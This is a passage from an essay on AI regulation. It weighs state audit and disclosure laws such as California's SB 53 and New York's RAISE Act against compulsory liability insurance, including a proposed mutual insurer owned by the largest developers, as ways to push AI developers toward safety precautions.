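Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, annual and carried out by certified auditors, but they were nearly useless to the regulator. The effect of the Illinois law will therefore depend on who selects the auditor, whether the fee pays for thorough work and whether anyone checks the result. If developers can choose their auditors, lenient ones will have an advantage. Auditors' concern for their reputations may limit this, although the same concern did not stop rating agencies from giving high ratings to bad mortgage securities. A yearly audit may also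 come too late for a model that is trained, used and replaced within a few months.

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and every covered developer to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It may remove trade secrets from what it publishes but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

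New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500m in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1m, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may therefore influence developers mainly through publicity and through lawsuits that use a company's own statements against it.

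A reporting deadline has little effect until the company recognises what has happened, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face case. An auditor could test whether a company would notice such an incident, which a disclosure law cannot do by itself.

These state laws may not last. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than passing nothing.

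### How an insurer could make a developer careful

Unlike an auditor, an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Trout asks when this incentive leads insurance to reduce harm overall, despite the moral hazard that cover creates. The insurer can charge careful firms less, inspect them, make them bear the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover those that ignore a safety standard. It can exclude a dangerous activity from the policy, so that the developer pays for any resulting harm. It can also fund safety research, since it pays fewer claims when its customers have fewer accidents.

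The judgment-proof firm in the earlier example has $5bn of assets. A $200m precaution would cut the chance of a $100bn accident from 2% to 1%, but it would save the firm only $50m in expected losses, so the firm skips it. Now suppose the law requires the firm to carry $20bn of insurance, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. If the insurer can verify the precaution, taking it lowers the premium from $400m to $200m. The firm then saves $250m, which is more than the precaution costs, so it takes the precaution. If the insurer cannot verify the precaution, the premium is the same either way and the firm still skips it.

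Besides verification, insurers have difficulty pricing the risk. They price car accidents from millions of past claims, but there has never been an AI catastrophe to learn from. If an insurer believes that the yearly chance of one is between 0.1% and 5%, a fair premium for $20bn of cover could be anything from $20m to $1bn. With so much uncertainty, a discount for good safety work is mostly guesswork.

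AI losses may also happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1m because of a faulty AI system. If the faults are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see 150. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, there are no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average cost is $100m a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $10bn available to survive a bad year.

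Competition can make insurers careless as well. An insurer that asks few questions and charges too little will win customers from a stricter one, and may profit for years before the disaster it underpriced happens. Trout cites critics of regulation by insurance who have found insurers underpricing risks to gain market share and encouraging customers to comply superficially or hide information.

Finally, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond its policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $20bn, the insurer would give no discount for a precaution that reduced the damage from $100bn to $30bn, because it would lose $20bn either way. Insurance can do even less about a disaster that destroys the insurer or kills the people it was supposed to compensate.

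### What insurers cover now

Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a large loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by a fault in a single model.

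Insurers sell specialist cover for smaller problems. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from chatbot errors. AI developers have found it harder to buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a single copyright case.

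The insurance market has therefore developed mostly around ordinary faults, where Trout expects insurance to add least because market pressure already gives sellers a reason to fix them. Trout thinks insurance could do more about catastrophes that harm bystanders, but standard policies usually exclude these.

Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, a specialised insurer that they own together. A single insurer would face no competitive pressure to lower its standards, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' precautions, much as American reactor owners do under their shared liability scheme. The rule would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still be covering its own losses. Trout's employer could gain from compulsory cover, although it did not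 fund the research.

A mutual would bring back the problem of clients choosing their auditor, since the developers it inspected would also own it. Each developer would want the others to be careful, but all might prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, especially if they expected the government to pay for the worst disasters. An outside regulator would still have to check the mutual's standards and reserves. If the mutual could not raise enough money, the government would have to either stop the developers or guarantee their cover, and a cheap guarantee would remove much of the developers' reason to be careful.
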